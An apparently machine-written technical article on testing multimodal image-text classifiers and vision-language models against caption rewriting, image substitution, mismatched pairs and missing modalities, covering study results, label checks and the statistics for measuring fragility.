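# Testing multimodal classifiers against changes in one or both modalities: caption rewriting, image substitution, mismatched pairs and other perturbations

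## Multimodal classifiers and the finding that added text misleads them

A multimodal classifier assigns one label to an input that combines two or more kinds of data (modalities), such as text, images, audio or video. The input is usually an image with text. Researchers have built these classifiers to sort posts after a disaster, find hateful memes and flag false news. In these tasks, the picture and the words tend to carry different parts of the message.

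Someone in a flooded town might post a photograph of a road bridge with one span lying in brown water, along with the text "No way across since last night. We are fine." A relief organisation wants to file every incoming post under one of five headings: damage to infrastructure, rescue and donation efforts, affected individuals, other relevant information, or not humanitarian. A reader can't tell from the text alone what blocks the way, and without the text, the photograph could be years old. A classifier that reads both should answer "damage to infrastructure", and should still do so if the sender words the post a little differently.

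### Three designs

The designs differ mainly in fusion, the step at which a classifier combines what it has computed from each modality.

The simplest fusion classifiers run each modality through its own encoder, a network that turns the input into a vector (a list of numbers), and then join the vectors. Verma, Vinay and colleagues (2022) built a typical one in *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions*. They trained a text-only classifier on top of BERT, a 2018 language model, and an image-only classifier on top of VGG-16, a 2015 image network. They then joined the vectors from each classifier's next-to-last layer end to end and trained a small network to predict a label from the result. The text and image don't interact before that point. Other fusion models mix the modalities earlier. METER (2022), for example, passes the outputs of an image encoder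 and a text encoder through further layers trained on images and text together.

CLIP, from 2021, is the best-known two-tower model. It too has an image encoder and a text encoder, but no joint network on top. Its developers trained the encoders on 400 million captioned images to give each picture and its caption nearby vectors in a shared space. The model computes only how close the two vectors in a pair are. One can classify a picture with CLIP by writing each label as a short text and picking the one whose vector is nearest to the picture's. Classifying a picture together with the text of its post normally requires training another classifier on the two vectors, which makes CLIP the front end of a fusion model.

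A vision-language model (VLM) is a generative model that takes images and text and writes text. It becomes a classifier when the user lists the labels in the prompt and asks for one of them. The tester reads the label from the answer or compares the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters. This requires no training on the task, but the prompt combines the post with the user's instructions, so the wording around a caption can affect the answer as well as the caption itself.

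### Diluting a post

Earlier tests of text-only models appended random web links, or phrases such as "and true is true", on the assumption that a sound model should ignore them. Verma and colleagues wanted a change that a real user might make to a post with a picture. They proposed cross-modal dilution, which adds text describing some of what the picture already shows. This text gives a classifier that uses both modalities almost no new information, so its prediction should not change, provided the correct label stays the same.

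Their generator, XMD, starts from keywords. A keyword extractor picks up to five single words from the post. For the image, XMD uses a pre-trained detector that can detect 150 common kinds of object, and keeps the objects that fill at least a tenth of the picture. The flood post might yield "night", "bridge" and "water".

A language model then writes around the keywords. It inserts words between the given ones, round after round, until it predicts "no insertion" at every gap. Verma and colleagues trained it in two stages. For five passes through the training data it learned to rebuild genuine posts from the posts' own keywords, which taught it the style of the domain; the loss for this task is $L_{gen}$. For one more pass they added a term that depends on how the classifier under test reacts to the generated text:

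$$L = L_{gen} + \lambda L_{adv}, \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

$$L_{adv} = -\big(y \log \hat{y} + (1-y)\log(1-\hat{y})\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the total probability that the classifier gives to the wrong labels, and $y$ is 1 when its predicted label is wrong and 0 when it is right. The term is meant to favour words that cause errors, but as printed it does so only for posts that the classifier already gets wrong. When the classifier is right, $y$ is 0 and the loss falls as $\hat{y}$ falls, which favours text that keeps the classifier right. Anyone rebuilding the test should probably use $-\log \hat{y}$ for every post.

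At test time, the generator receives keywords from both the text and the image, and the testers append its output to the post. They don't change the image, the original text or the classifier.

Verma and colleagues ran this on 955 disaster-related test posts from Twitter, with the five headings above, and 318 test posts from Reddit, with four sentiment labels (creepy, rage, gore, happy). They compared XMD with simpler ways of adding text. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

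| Text added to the post | F1, crisis posts | F1, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.793 |
| A random URL | 0.705 | 0.773 |
| Keywords from the image | 0.733 | 0.783 |
| A caption from a captioning model (SCST) | 0.666 | 0.671 |
| The text of the post with the most similar image | 0.642 | 0.665 |
| A continuation by GPT-2, fine-tuned on such posts | 0.628 | 0.652 |
| XMD dilution | 0.564 | 0.614 |

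XMD causes a relative drop (the fall in score divided by the score on the unchanged data) of about 23% on both collections, compared with 4% and 3% for the random URL.

On the crisis posts, the damage looks larger in F1 than in accuracy, which fell from 0.828 to 0.718, a relative drop of 13%. The reported recall and accuracy differ, so the F1 must be an average that gives every class equal weight. One of the five classes, affected individuals, holds only 1% of the posts, so a few errors in that class can change the average considerably.

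XMD adds 38 words to posts that average 12, so about three quarters of a diluted post is machine-written. But the content of the addition matters more than its length. When Verma and colleagues cut the dilutions to about 20 words, F1 was still only 0.571, while five random URLs in a row left it at 0.693.

It is harder to tell how much of the drop comes from training the generator against the classifier. A version that used only image keywords and no adversarial term lowered F1 on crisis posts to 0.643. Adding the adversarial term lowered it to 0.624, and also adding the post's own keywords lowered it to 0.564. Verma and colleagues did not publish a run with the post's keywords but without the adversarial term, so both may have contributed to the last drop. The captioning row in the table is clearer evidence because nobody tuned that captioning model to cause errors. It added only about nine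 words, and F1 still fell by 9% on crisis posts and 15% on sentiment.

The classifier also relied heavily on text. On the crisis posts, the text-only classifier reached an F1 of 0.713, the image-only classifier 0.429, and the combined classifier 0.734. Dilution therefore altered the modality that contributed nearly all of the classifier's performance, and a classifier with a stronger image side might have been less affected.

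Verma and colleagues tested whether diluted posts could pass as real by showing crowd workers 100 crisis posts, half of them diluted, and collecting three ratings for each on a five-point scale. The originals averaged 3.61 (standard deviation 0.53) and the diluted posts 3.38 (0.39). A t-test gave p = 0.24, which they took as evidence that the diluted posts were realistic.

The test cannot support that conclusion. A p-value of 0.24 means that a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if there were no true difference, and a small sample can easily give a p-value that high when the difference is real. Judging from the p-value, the true gap could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6 points. Showing equivalence requires choosing in advance a gap small enough to ignore, say 0.2 points, and checking that the whole confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2 points. The published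 figures are also hard to reconcile. With fifty posts per group, the reported standard deviations would give p near 0.015, a significant difference in favour of the originals, and Verma and colleagues do not state what they counted as one observation. The diluted posts may well be plausible, but they were probably a little less plausible than the real ones.

Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails in some cases. In false news about a celebrity, the detector returns words like "man" and "smile", which have nothing to do with the claim. Hateful memes often offend through an implied comparison, which a literal list of objects doesn't capture.

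### Inserting attributes

A year later, Ramshetty, Verma and Kumar (2023) tried a much lighter edit in *Cross-Modal Attribute Insertions for Assessing the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Learning*. Their method adds a word or two inside the sentence, so that "girl on a chair" becomes "little girl on a wooden chair".

An object detector lists the things in the picture with their attributes, such as colour, size or material. Wherever the text names one of those things, or something close to it in meaning, the method opens a blank before the noun. BERT proposes three words for the blank, and each candidate $w_i$ receives a score with three parts:

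$$S(w_i) = \lambda_1 p_i + \lambda_2 s_i + \lambda_3 d_i$$

The first part, $p_i$, is BERT's probability for the word in that sentence. The second, $s_i$, is the word's similarity to the attribute that the detector found. The third, $d_i$, is the distance between the picture and the altered sentence, measured by CLIP. Each part sums to one over the three candidates, the weights are 1, 5 and 5, and the candidate with the highest score is chosen. $p_i$ and $s_i$ are higher for words that fit, while $d_i$ is higher for words that take the sentence further from its picture, which is meant to provoke errors.

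Ramshetty and colleagues tested two models. CLIP ranked images by how well they matched a caption, which is a ranking task rather than classification. Its mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank of the right image) fell from 0.632 to 0.536, a relative drop of 15%. METER was tested as a three-way multimodal classifier on an entailment task, deciding whether a sentence follows from a picture, contradicts it, or does neither. Its F1 fell from 0.791 to 0.625, a relative drop of about 20%. These drops are large given that the method inserted an average of only 1.7 words per caption and 1.3 words per sentence in the entailment task.

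Using the picture to make the edits did not make them more harmful to METER, however. CLARE, a text-only tool that replaces, inserts and merges words, lowered its F1 slightly further, to 0.618, and randomly deleting words lowered it to 0.740. Using the picture did improve the quality of the altered captions. When annotators compared them side by side, a majority preferred the attribute insertions in 63% of cases and CLARE's versions in 26%. Captions with attribute insertions were rated 4.07 out of five, against 4.12 for the originals. This comparison also rests on a non-significant t-test, but the evidence is better because, with 50 captions a side, the gap lies between about −0.1 and 0.2 points, which most people would accept as close enough.

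In a side experiment, Ramshetty and colleagues chose words only by $d_i$, and the mean reciprocal rank fell to 0.499. When they reversed the sign, choosing the words that bring the sentence closest to the picture, it rose to 0.672, above the score for the original captions. The same kind of insertion can therefore lower or raise the score, depending on which of three candidate words is added. This result is partly circular, since CLIP both selected the words and was the model tested. Selection by $s_i$ alone, which does not involve CLIP, gave 0.593, a drop of 6%. That is probably the fairest estimate of how much ordinary added adjectives reduce the score, and it is well under half of the headline 15%.

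### Newer models

Both studies used older models, and few people would now choose BERT with VGG-16 for a new system. No one appears to have published a direct replication of the dilution test on current VLMs, but several papers from 2026 run similar tests using questions about pictures.

*MoGround* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on four-option questions whose answer is in the picture but not in its caption, with and without the caption. Adding the caption led models to miss between 3.4% (InternVL3-8B) and 13.6% (the older LLaVA-1.5-7B) of the questions they had answered correctly from the picture alone. Filler text of the same length had a smaller effect, consistent with the length check of 2022. On questions from an established benchmark, the range was lower, 0.6% to 5.3%. Accuracy falls by less than these rates because the caption also corrects some wrong answers.

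In *When Helpful Text Hurts*, Le Thi Thanh, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) gave six VLMs, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, the same picture and question with different kinds of text. Descriptions that were true of the picture but irrelevant to the question changed accuracy by −1.7 to +2.0 percentage points, while false descriptions that subtly favoured one wrong option lowered it by 6 to 54 points. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports an average performance drop of over 48.2% after a single round of persuasive text that contradicts the image.

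The way added text is introduced also matters, at least for some models. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) added unrelated encyclopedia text to yes/no questions about pictures. On the benchmark MME, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 4.3% of its answers when the text was added alone, and 42.0% when a line before the text introduced it as a caption possibly related to the image. The line made little difference to InternVL3, which changed 7.8% of its answers without it and 7.9% with it.

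So text that is merely related to the picture seems to affect recent VLMs much less than it affected the 2022 fusion classifier, while text that argues for a wrong answer affects them a great deal. The comparison is loose. These papers used questions, whereas Verma and colleagues used social media posts, and none of these papers trained a generator against the model under test. The three experiments that added captions, descriptions or encyclopedia text also used only open models of at most about 8 billion parameters.

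### Other variations

Verma and colleagues ended by encouraging others to "investigate other cross-modal variations", meaning changes to one or both modalities that alter how they relate to each other. Dilution and attribute insertion leave many such changes untested, since both only add text.

Tests can also change the picture. In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), 13 models were a median of 5.0 points less accurate with a random image from another question than with no image, so wrong and missing images need separate tests. Sometimes the image and text are both unchanged and only the pairing is false. *MMMMM* (2026), a taxonomy of misinformation, gives the example of a post that presents a genuine photograph of a festival crowd from 2021 as the crowd at a political rally. The same words can also appear either in the caption or inside the picture, as in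 memes and screenshots, and a model may answer differently depending on where they appear, as *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) describes.

The table groups these changes into perturbation families by the kind of operation used, with the flood post as the example. Dilution and attribute insertion fall under caption rewriting.

| Family | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface noise | Letters, words or pixels suffer small damage; the content stays recognisable | "No way acros since lst night", or a blurred photograph |
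| Caption rewriting | The text says more, says less or uses other words; the image stays | "We can't get over the river. All safe here." |
| Image substitution | Another picture, chosen for a purpose, replaces the original; the text stays | The same bridge, photographed before the flood |
| Mismatched pairs | An image and a text that do not belong together meet, each intact | The flood text under a picture of a birthday cake |
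| A missing modality | One of the two inputs is absent | The text with no photograph |
| Content moved between text and image | Words pass from the caption into the picture, or the other way | The two sentences printed across the photograph, with an empty caption |

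## Setting the expected answer and the measure before testing

Suppose someone rewrites the text of the flood post, and the classifier moves it from "damage to infrastructure" to "other relevant information". If the new text still says that nobody can cross, the classifier has made a mistake. If the new text says only "We are fine", the photograph could be years old, and the new answer may be better than the old one. A score computed against the old label counts both as errors. A changed prediction is evidence of fragility only if the tester knows the correct label for the altered post. It is best to decide on that label before running the classifier, so that the result can't influence the choice.

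Software testers have a similar problem, because the right output is hard to determine for many programs. Metamorphic testing, the subject of the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), avoids this problem by running a program on related inputs and checking how the outputs relate. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives the rule that a test reports a fault when the required relation holds between the inputs but not between the outputs. In a perturbation test, the relation between the inputs is a claim such as "these two posts deserve the same label". If that claim is false, a changed prediction is not evidence of a fault.

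### Three kinds of expected answer

A change to a post can preserve its correct label, give it a different one, or leave it with no correct label.

When a change preserves the label, the prediction should stay the same. The caption "We can't get over the river. All safe here." under the photograph of the broken bridge still reports damage to infrastructure. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced this as the invariance test, part of CheckList, a method for testing language models. One of the tests swapped place names in tweets to airlines, which should not affect the sentiment. Commercial models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed it in 7.0%, 20.8% and 14.8% of cases, respectively.

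When a change alters the correct label, the prediction should move to a new label that the tester has named in advance. For example, if the text under the same photograph is changed to "A still from the disaster film we watched last night", the correct label becomes "not humanitarian". CheckList uses directional expectation tests for such changes, and the tester specifies either the new label or only the direction in which the prediction should move. For instance, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. When negative phrases like this one were added, the score from Google's model rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

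Both kinds of test compare predictions with each other, so they work on unlabelled posts. But a classifier can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a test in which experts slightly edit an example from a test set, usually so that the correct label changes, and record the new label. The original and its edits form a contrast set. Most edits took one to three minutes.

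One of their ten datasets, NLVR2, is multimodal. A model decides whether a sentence about two photographs is true. An expert might change "two" dogs to "three" in the sentence, or replace one photograph with a picture of a different number of dogs. LXMERT, an image-and-text model, was right on 76.4% of the original test set and 61.1% of the edited examples, but it got every example right in only 30.1% of the contrast sets. With about three examples per set, guessing would get roughly one set in eight entirely right.

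Gardner and colleagues did not use models in the editing, so that the edits would not target any one model's quirks. They also warn that contrast sets can only reveal failures, since a model that passes may still fail on an edit that nobody wrote.

Some changes leave no correct label. When the flood text appears under a picture of a birthday cake, none of the five headings clearly fits, and the classifier should flag the pair or abstain. Many classifiers have no way to do this, so the tester has to add one, such as an extra label for "image and text do not match" or a rule that the classifier abstains when its highest probability falls below a threshold. Answering "not humanitarian" does not count as abstaining, because a relief organisation would ignore a post with that label.

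Whether an edit changes the correct label depends on the task as well as the edit. Presenting a photograph of a festival crowd as a political rally doesn't change the correct label if the task is to find pictures of crowds, but it does if the task is to find false news. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a text example in which replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English.

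### A dilution that may change the label

One dilution baseline in the 2022 study adds the text of the post with the most similar image. Verma and colleagues note that the similar image could belong to a different class, and use this to explain why the added text was often off-topic. A difference in class also makes the correct label unclear. If the flood post gains the sentence "Drop off blankets at the school hall", it reports both a damaged bridge and a donation effort, and either label is defensible.

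Nobody has published how often this happened. It was probably common on the crisis posts, because the image network used for the similarity search predicted their class poorly. The image-only classifier was right on 52.8% of them, no better than always answering "not humanitarian". Adding the similar post's text lowered the combined classifier's accuracy from 82.8% to 75.1%, a net loss of about 74 correct answers on 955 posts. Changed labels in 8% of the posts could account for the whole drop.

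This would be easy to check because every appended text comes from a labelled post. One could compute the drop separately for posts whose neighbour has the same label, and a drop there would be much better evidence of fragility.

The XMD dilutions are less likely to change the label, since they describe the original post's picture and reuse the post's keywords. However, Verma and colleagues did not ask their raters which label the diluted posts should have.

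### Checking the label

The check that takes the least work is an automatic similarity threshold. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) applied one to 16 kinds of text perturbation, from typing errors to back-translation. A sentence encoder measures how similar the altered text is to the original. If the similarity is below the threshold, the program perturbs the sentence again, up to 100 times, and discards the example if no attempt passes.

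Two texts can be close in overall meaning and still deserve different labels. Changing "No" to "One" in "No way across", for example, reverses the message. The encoder also receives no image, so it can't detect when a small wording change makes the text wrong for its picture. Retrying favours the mildest of the random perturbations, and the posts it discards may be the ones where small changes matter most, so the final test can be easier than described.

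*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that if the filter accepts a text whose meaning has changed, there is no reason to expect the same prediction, and the flaw is in the filter. Such mistakes can be frequent. Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that attack text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. Both programs already used similarity thresholds. When people rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 that Morris and colleagues considered acceptable.

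They then raised TextFooler's thresholds until the average rating was about 4, and added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, its success rate fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. Stricter thresholds also reject some good rewrites, so some of the lost successes were valid. But many of the original successes clearly came from rewrites that people would not accept.

Language models can also help filter test items. In the benchmark *DecisionRobust* (2026), two outside models answer most of the altered tasks without seeing the reference answer, and an item is kept only if both give that answer. People then review every text edit. However, two models can make the same mistake, and the filter also removes valid items that are hard. The developers also favour items that more models in a separate group get wrong, so the test is deliberately difficult and its scores should not be read as the failure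 rate on ordinary posts.

Human annotators can test the assumption directly by relabelling the altered posts. They see the altered image and text together, without the original post, its label or the classifier's answer, and choose from the same list of labels, plus "unclear". Including some unaltered posts helps show how often annotators disagree with the recorded label even when nothing has changed.

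*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a test of this kind, in which the majority vote of five workers was only 2% less accurate on altered film reviews than on the originals. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of their text datasets. Their accuracy hardly changed on film reviews, but on Quoref, a reading comprehension task, it fell by 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model. Part of the model's loss on Quoref is therefore probably due to harder or noisier questions. They did not test themselves on NLVR2, so the same could be true of LXMERT's 15-point loss there.

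For *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, three annotators judged 200 altered examples for each kind of change. Ordinary changes preserved the label in at least 99.5% of cases, and misleading captions in 94.5%. The lower figure makes sense, since a caption written to support a wrong answer will sometimes make that answer reasonable. With a sample of 200, the true rate of changed labels could be as high as about 1.5% even if the annotators find none.

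The wording of the question also matters. Qiu and colleagues asked ten volunteers to judge whether the image and text in altered pairs could still be considered a pair. Each volunteer judged 5,000 pairs, and they accepted 99.0% overall. That question suits image retrieval, where the task is to match captions with pictures, but it doesn't settle the label in visual entailment, another of their tasks. One of their sample edits changes "An orange metal bowl strainer" to "An old orange metal bowl strainer". The text still matches the image well enough to be considered a pair, but if the picture gives no clue to the strainer's age, the correct label changes from "entailment" to "neutral". The attribute insertions that Ramshetty and colleagues tested on entailment could change the correct label in the same way.

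Image edits need checking too. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) checked 100 pairs of edited images and found 18 faulty ones, where the edit had failed or had also changed something else. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) treats crops and background masks as label-preserving by construction, but this holds only if the evidence stays in the picture. A crop that cuts off the broken span of the bridge may change the label. As a control, the same paper removes the evidence on purpose. Support for the correct answer should then fall, and if it doesn't, the model probably wasn't using that evidence.

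Some faulty edits are still useful. The annotators for *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) sorted generated errors into valid ones, invalid ones, and ones that should not affect the score, such as paraphrases. A tester can sort edits the same way and move each one to the test that matches its true effect.

### Agreement between annotators

Agreement statistics measure how consistently annotators answer the question. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement that would arise if each annotator assigned labels at random at their own usual rates:

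$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

When nearly all labels are the same, chance agreement is already high, and a few disagreements can make kappa low. Suppose two annotators judge 200 rewrites. Each marks eight as having changed the label, but only two of the eight are the same. They agree on 188 rewrites, or 94%. Chance agreement is $0.96^2 + 0.04^2 = 0.923$, so kappa is only 0.22.

The annotators still agree about most of the rewrites, since both accept 186 of them. But they can't reliably identify the exceptions, because they agree on only two of the 14 rewrites that at least one of them marked. The other 12 need a third opinion. Publishing the counts along with kappa lets readers see both facts.

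Annotators can agree closely and still share a mistake or be answering the wrong question. The raters in the dilution study reached 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic, but they were judging whether posts looked real.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | How to compute it | Best use | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drop | The fall in score after the change, divided by the original score | Label-preserving changes, with labelled data | Losses and gains that cancel out |
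| Flip rate | The share of examples whose predicted label changes | Label-preserving changes, with or without labelled data | Whether the old or the new answer was right |
| Pair accuracy | The share of pairs on which the classifier is right both times | Label-changing changes | Whether it failed on the original or the altered version |
| Change in predicted probability | The probability of a chosen label after the change, minus its probability before | Expected directions, and shifts too small to cause a flip | Whether the final answer changes |

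Qiu and colleagues call relative drop the MultiModal Impact score. Pair accuracy is the two-example version of the contrast-set score. It suits tests where the edit changes the label, because a classifier that ignores the edit gives both versions the same answer and so has a pair accuracy of zero, even though it can reach 50% accuracy over all the examples.

For models like CLIP, testers can measure changes in the image-text similarity score much as they would measure changes in probability. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages the absolute change in score after a paraphrase, which should be small. For captions with a wrong object, colour or number, it averages the fall in score and counts how often the true caption scores higher. Both tests are necessary because a model that gave every caption the same score would get a perfect result on paraphrases.

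For pairs with no correct label, the tester should report both how often the classifier flags them and how often it flags unaltered posts, because a classifier that flags everything would score perfectly on the first measure alone.

### A worked example

For example, a classifier might sort posts into "humanitarian" and "not humanitarian" and be tested on 1,000 posts, each with one rewrite that should preserve the label. It classifies 820 of the originals and 790 of the rewrites correctly. It gets both versions right for 760 posts and both wrong for 150. For 60 posts it gets only the original right (losses), and for 30 it gets only the rewrite right (gains).

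The relative drop is 30/820, or 3.7%. The flip rate is 90/1,000, or 9%, because with two labels every loss and every gain is a flip. The relative drop makes the classifier look steadier because the gains cancel half the losses.

McNemar's test checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, and without the continuity correction that some software applies, the statistic is

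$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-30)^2}{90} = 10$$

With one degree of freedom, p is about 0.002. A test that treated the originals and the rewrites as unrelated posts would give a p of about 0.09. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in accuracy runs from about 1 to 5 percentage points, so accuracy probably fell, but by an uncertain amount. If there are fewer than about 25 losses and gains in total, an exact binomial version of the test is safer.

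Suppose blind relabelling finds that 100 of the rewrites changed the correct label. With only two labels, this means the tester marked every answer on those rewrites incorrectly. These 100 pairs belong in a separate label-changing test. The result for the other 900 depends on which 100 pairs are removed.

| Where the 100 altered labels fall | Right on the other 900, before → after | Losses, gains | McNemar's statistic | Right answers on the 100 rewrites |
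|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on posts it had marked right both times | 720 → 690 | 60, 30 | 10 (p = 0.002) | 0 |
| On all kinds of post in proportion | 738 → 711 | 54, 27 | 9 (p = 0.003) | 21 |
| On 40 losses, and 60 posts it had marked right both times | 720 → 730 | 20, 30 | 2 (p = 0.16) | 40 |

If all 100 altered labels fall on posts the classifier seemed to get right both times, it is worse than it first appeared, because it is still fragile on the valid rewrites and also missed every real change of label. If 40 of the losses had altered labels, the evidence of fragility disappears, because those 40 "errors" were correct responses to a new meaning. A reasonable classifier is more likely to change its answer when the meaning changes, so real results are probably closer to the last row than to the first.

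Relabelling only the losses can only improve the classifier's result, because it leaves out the posts where the label changed and the prediction wrongly stayed the same. A fairer audit covers every flip and a random sample of the other posts. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) makes a related correction for attacks on text classifiers, using people's judgements of similarity to estimate a "real" success rate.

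### Many perturbations, and answers that vary

Qiu and colleagues' benchmark has 145 perturbations, counting each severity level separately. If none had any effect, about seven would still be significant at the 0.05 level by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. The result in the worked example, with a p-value of 0.0016 before rounding, passes with 20 perturbations, where the threshold is 0.0025, but fails with 145, where the threshold is about 0.0003. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest of 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

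Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm. For a first screening of many perturbations, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is often more useful, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. With $m$ tests, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and counts the tests with the $k$ smallest p-values as findings.

None of these methods corrects the size of an effect. The largest of 20 drops is probably an overestimate because chance likely contributed to it, so the tester should measure it again on fresh posts. Rewrites of the same post are not independent, so the tester should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole posts together with all their rewrites.

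VLMs add another source of error because they may answer the same question differently on two runs. If a VLM gives its usual answer to a two-way question 95% of the time, two runs on the same unaltered post will disagree with probability $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05$, or 9.5%. That is slightly more than the flip rate in the worked example.

The tester should run the unaltered posts at least twice and report the flip rate between those runs next to the flip rate after the change. Random variation distorts the relative drop much less than it distorts the flip rate, because it produces roughly as many gains as losses.

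By running each version several times, the tester can also estimate how often the VLM is right on each post before and after the change, and compare the two estimates post by post. Five runs on each of 200 posts still give only 200 independent observations.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, removes most of the variation. *Would you still call this Dax?* used it by default in its experiments, and it is sensible for comparing models. But if the deployed classifier will sample its answers, the test should sample them too.

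## Measuring what the classifier takes from each modality

A classifier that ignores pictures will pass every image test in which the correct label stays the same and fail every one in which it changes. For example, its prediction won't change if a tester blurs or crops the photograph of the broken bridge, or swaps in a second photograph of the same bridge. Passing or failing these tests doesn't show how well the classifier interprets pictures, because it doesn't use them. The same applies to text, so it makes sense to measure modality reliance (how far the predictions depend on each modality) before running any other test.

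Single-modality models give a first hint of how much each modality contributes. In the dilution study, the text-only classifier did almost as well on the crisis posts as the combined one, so the pictures seem to have added little. But the two models were trained separately, and the combined classifier could depend heavily on pictures and still score about the same as the text-only one. To measure that dependence, the tester has to change the combined classifier's inputs, either by removing a modality or by pairing each text with pictures from other posts.

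### Removing one modality

Most fusion classifiers can't run on one modality alone, so the tester has to substitute something for the missing input. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists a mask token, zeroed features and a learned placeholder as options. A blank image is another. Each can distort the result.

The classifier still receives visual input when the image is blank, because the encoder turns the blank image into an ordinary vector. This vector may lie close to those of night scenes or dark screenshots, in which case the classifier treats the post as if it came with one of those. The colour of the blank image also matters, because many image encoders first subtract an average colour from the input. This turns a black image into extreme values and an image filled with the average colour into zeros.

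Setting features to zero skips the encoder, but it can bias the classifier's scores. Suppose the picture adds between 1 and 3 points to a classifier's score for "not humanitarian", and 2 on average. Setting the picture's features to zero lowers that score for every post, by 2 points on average, so the classifier labels too many posts humanitarian. Using the average feature vector of the training images instead avoids this shift, at least in a classifier that adds the two inputs' contributions together.

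A mask token can stand in for missing text only if the classifier has learned to treat it that way. BERT learned to treat the token as a word to predict, which is different from having no text.

A learned placeholder is a vector trained on examples with one input left out. It is the least disruptive option at test time, but it changes what the test measures, because the classifier has been trained to work without that modality. A classifier trained only on complete posts may do much worse without it.

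With a VLM, the tester can leave the picture out of the prompt. The tester should also remove any instruction that mentions the picture, or the model may reply that it can't see one.

The size of these distortions will vary between classifiers, so it is safest to try two replacements and count the predicted labels each time. If the classifier gives nearly every post the same label after the removal, the replacement itself is probably the cause. The score alone can hide this, because a classifier that always answers "yes" on a balanced two-class test gets an F1 of 0.667 for the "yes" class, which can pass for the score of a mediocre but working classifier.

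### Losing the picture and never having had it

Sui and colleagues measured how classifiers trained on text and images perform without the images. They used nine architectures: six fusion models, two classifiers built on CLIP, and BLIP-2 (a 2023 VLM) with a classification layer on top. They trained all nine on each of three datasets, giving 27 combinations: hateful memes, chest X-rays with their reports (IU-XRay), and the visual entailment dataset SNLI-VE without its neutral examples.

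For each combination, they compared three regimes. In the first, the model is trained and tested on both modalities. In the second, it is trained and tested on text, with a null input in place of the image. In the third, it is trained on both modalities but tested on text alone.

Removing the image from a jointly trained model lowered F1 by an average of 4.74 points across 27 combinations. The losses ranged from 0.08 to 20.29 points, with a median of 3.45, and five were above 10. Without the image, the jointly trained model scored below the text-only model in every combination, though by less than half a point in six.

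The loss can be split into two parts. With the training inputs written first and the test inputs second,

$$F_{\text{both, both}} - F_{\text{both, text}} = (F_{\text{both, both}} - F_{\text{text, text}}) + (F_{\text{text, text}} - F_{\text{both, text}})$$

The first bracket is how much the picture helps a model of this design. The second is the extra loss when a model trained with pictures is tested without them. Averaged over the 27 combinations, the first is 1.43 points and the second is 3.31, so about 70% of the average loss is unrelated to the information in the missing picture.

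| Model and dataset | Both, both | Text, text | Both, text | Total loss | Worth of the picture | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion with cross-attention, SNLI-VE | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 | 20.29 | 4.79 | 15.50 |
| Fusion with cross-attention, hateful memes | 68.82 | 68.41 | 57.63 | 11.19 | 0.41 | 10.78 |
| BLIP-2, SNLI-VE | 81.72 | 77.51 | 70.64 | 11.08 | 4.21 | 6.87 |
| Fusion by joining vectors, IU-XRay | 86.41 | 81.94 | 80.70 | 5.71 | 4.47 | 1.24 |
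| CLIP with averaged vectors, hateful memes | 67.14 | 66.95 | 66.87 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

In a model with cross-attention, the layers that process one modality also take input from the other. One such model scored 11 points lower on hateful memes when the pictures were removed, but a model of the same design trained without pictures scored only 0.41 points below the full model. A large loss after removal therefore shows that the classifier depends on the pictures, but not that the task requires them.

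Comparing single-modality versions of a model can rank the modalities differently from removing one modality from the jointly trained model. On hateful memes, the text-only version of this model scores higher than the image-only version (68.41 against 66.58), which suggests that text matters more. But removing the text from the jointly trained model lowers the score by 5.50 points, about half the drop from removing the image.

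Sui and colleagues attribute the extra loss to dependencies between the modalities that the model learns in joint training. Some of the extra loss may simply come from the null input being unfamiliar to the jointly trained model. The text-only model was trained with that input throughout, while the jointly trained model first received it in the test.

### Remedies for a missing modality

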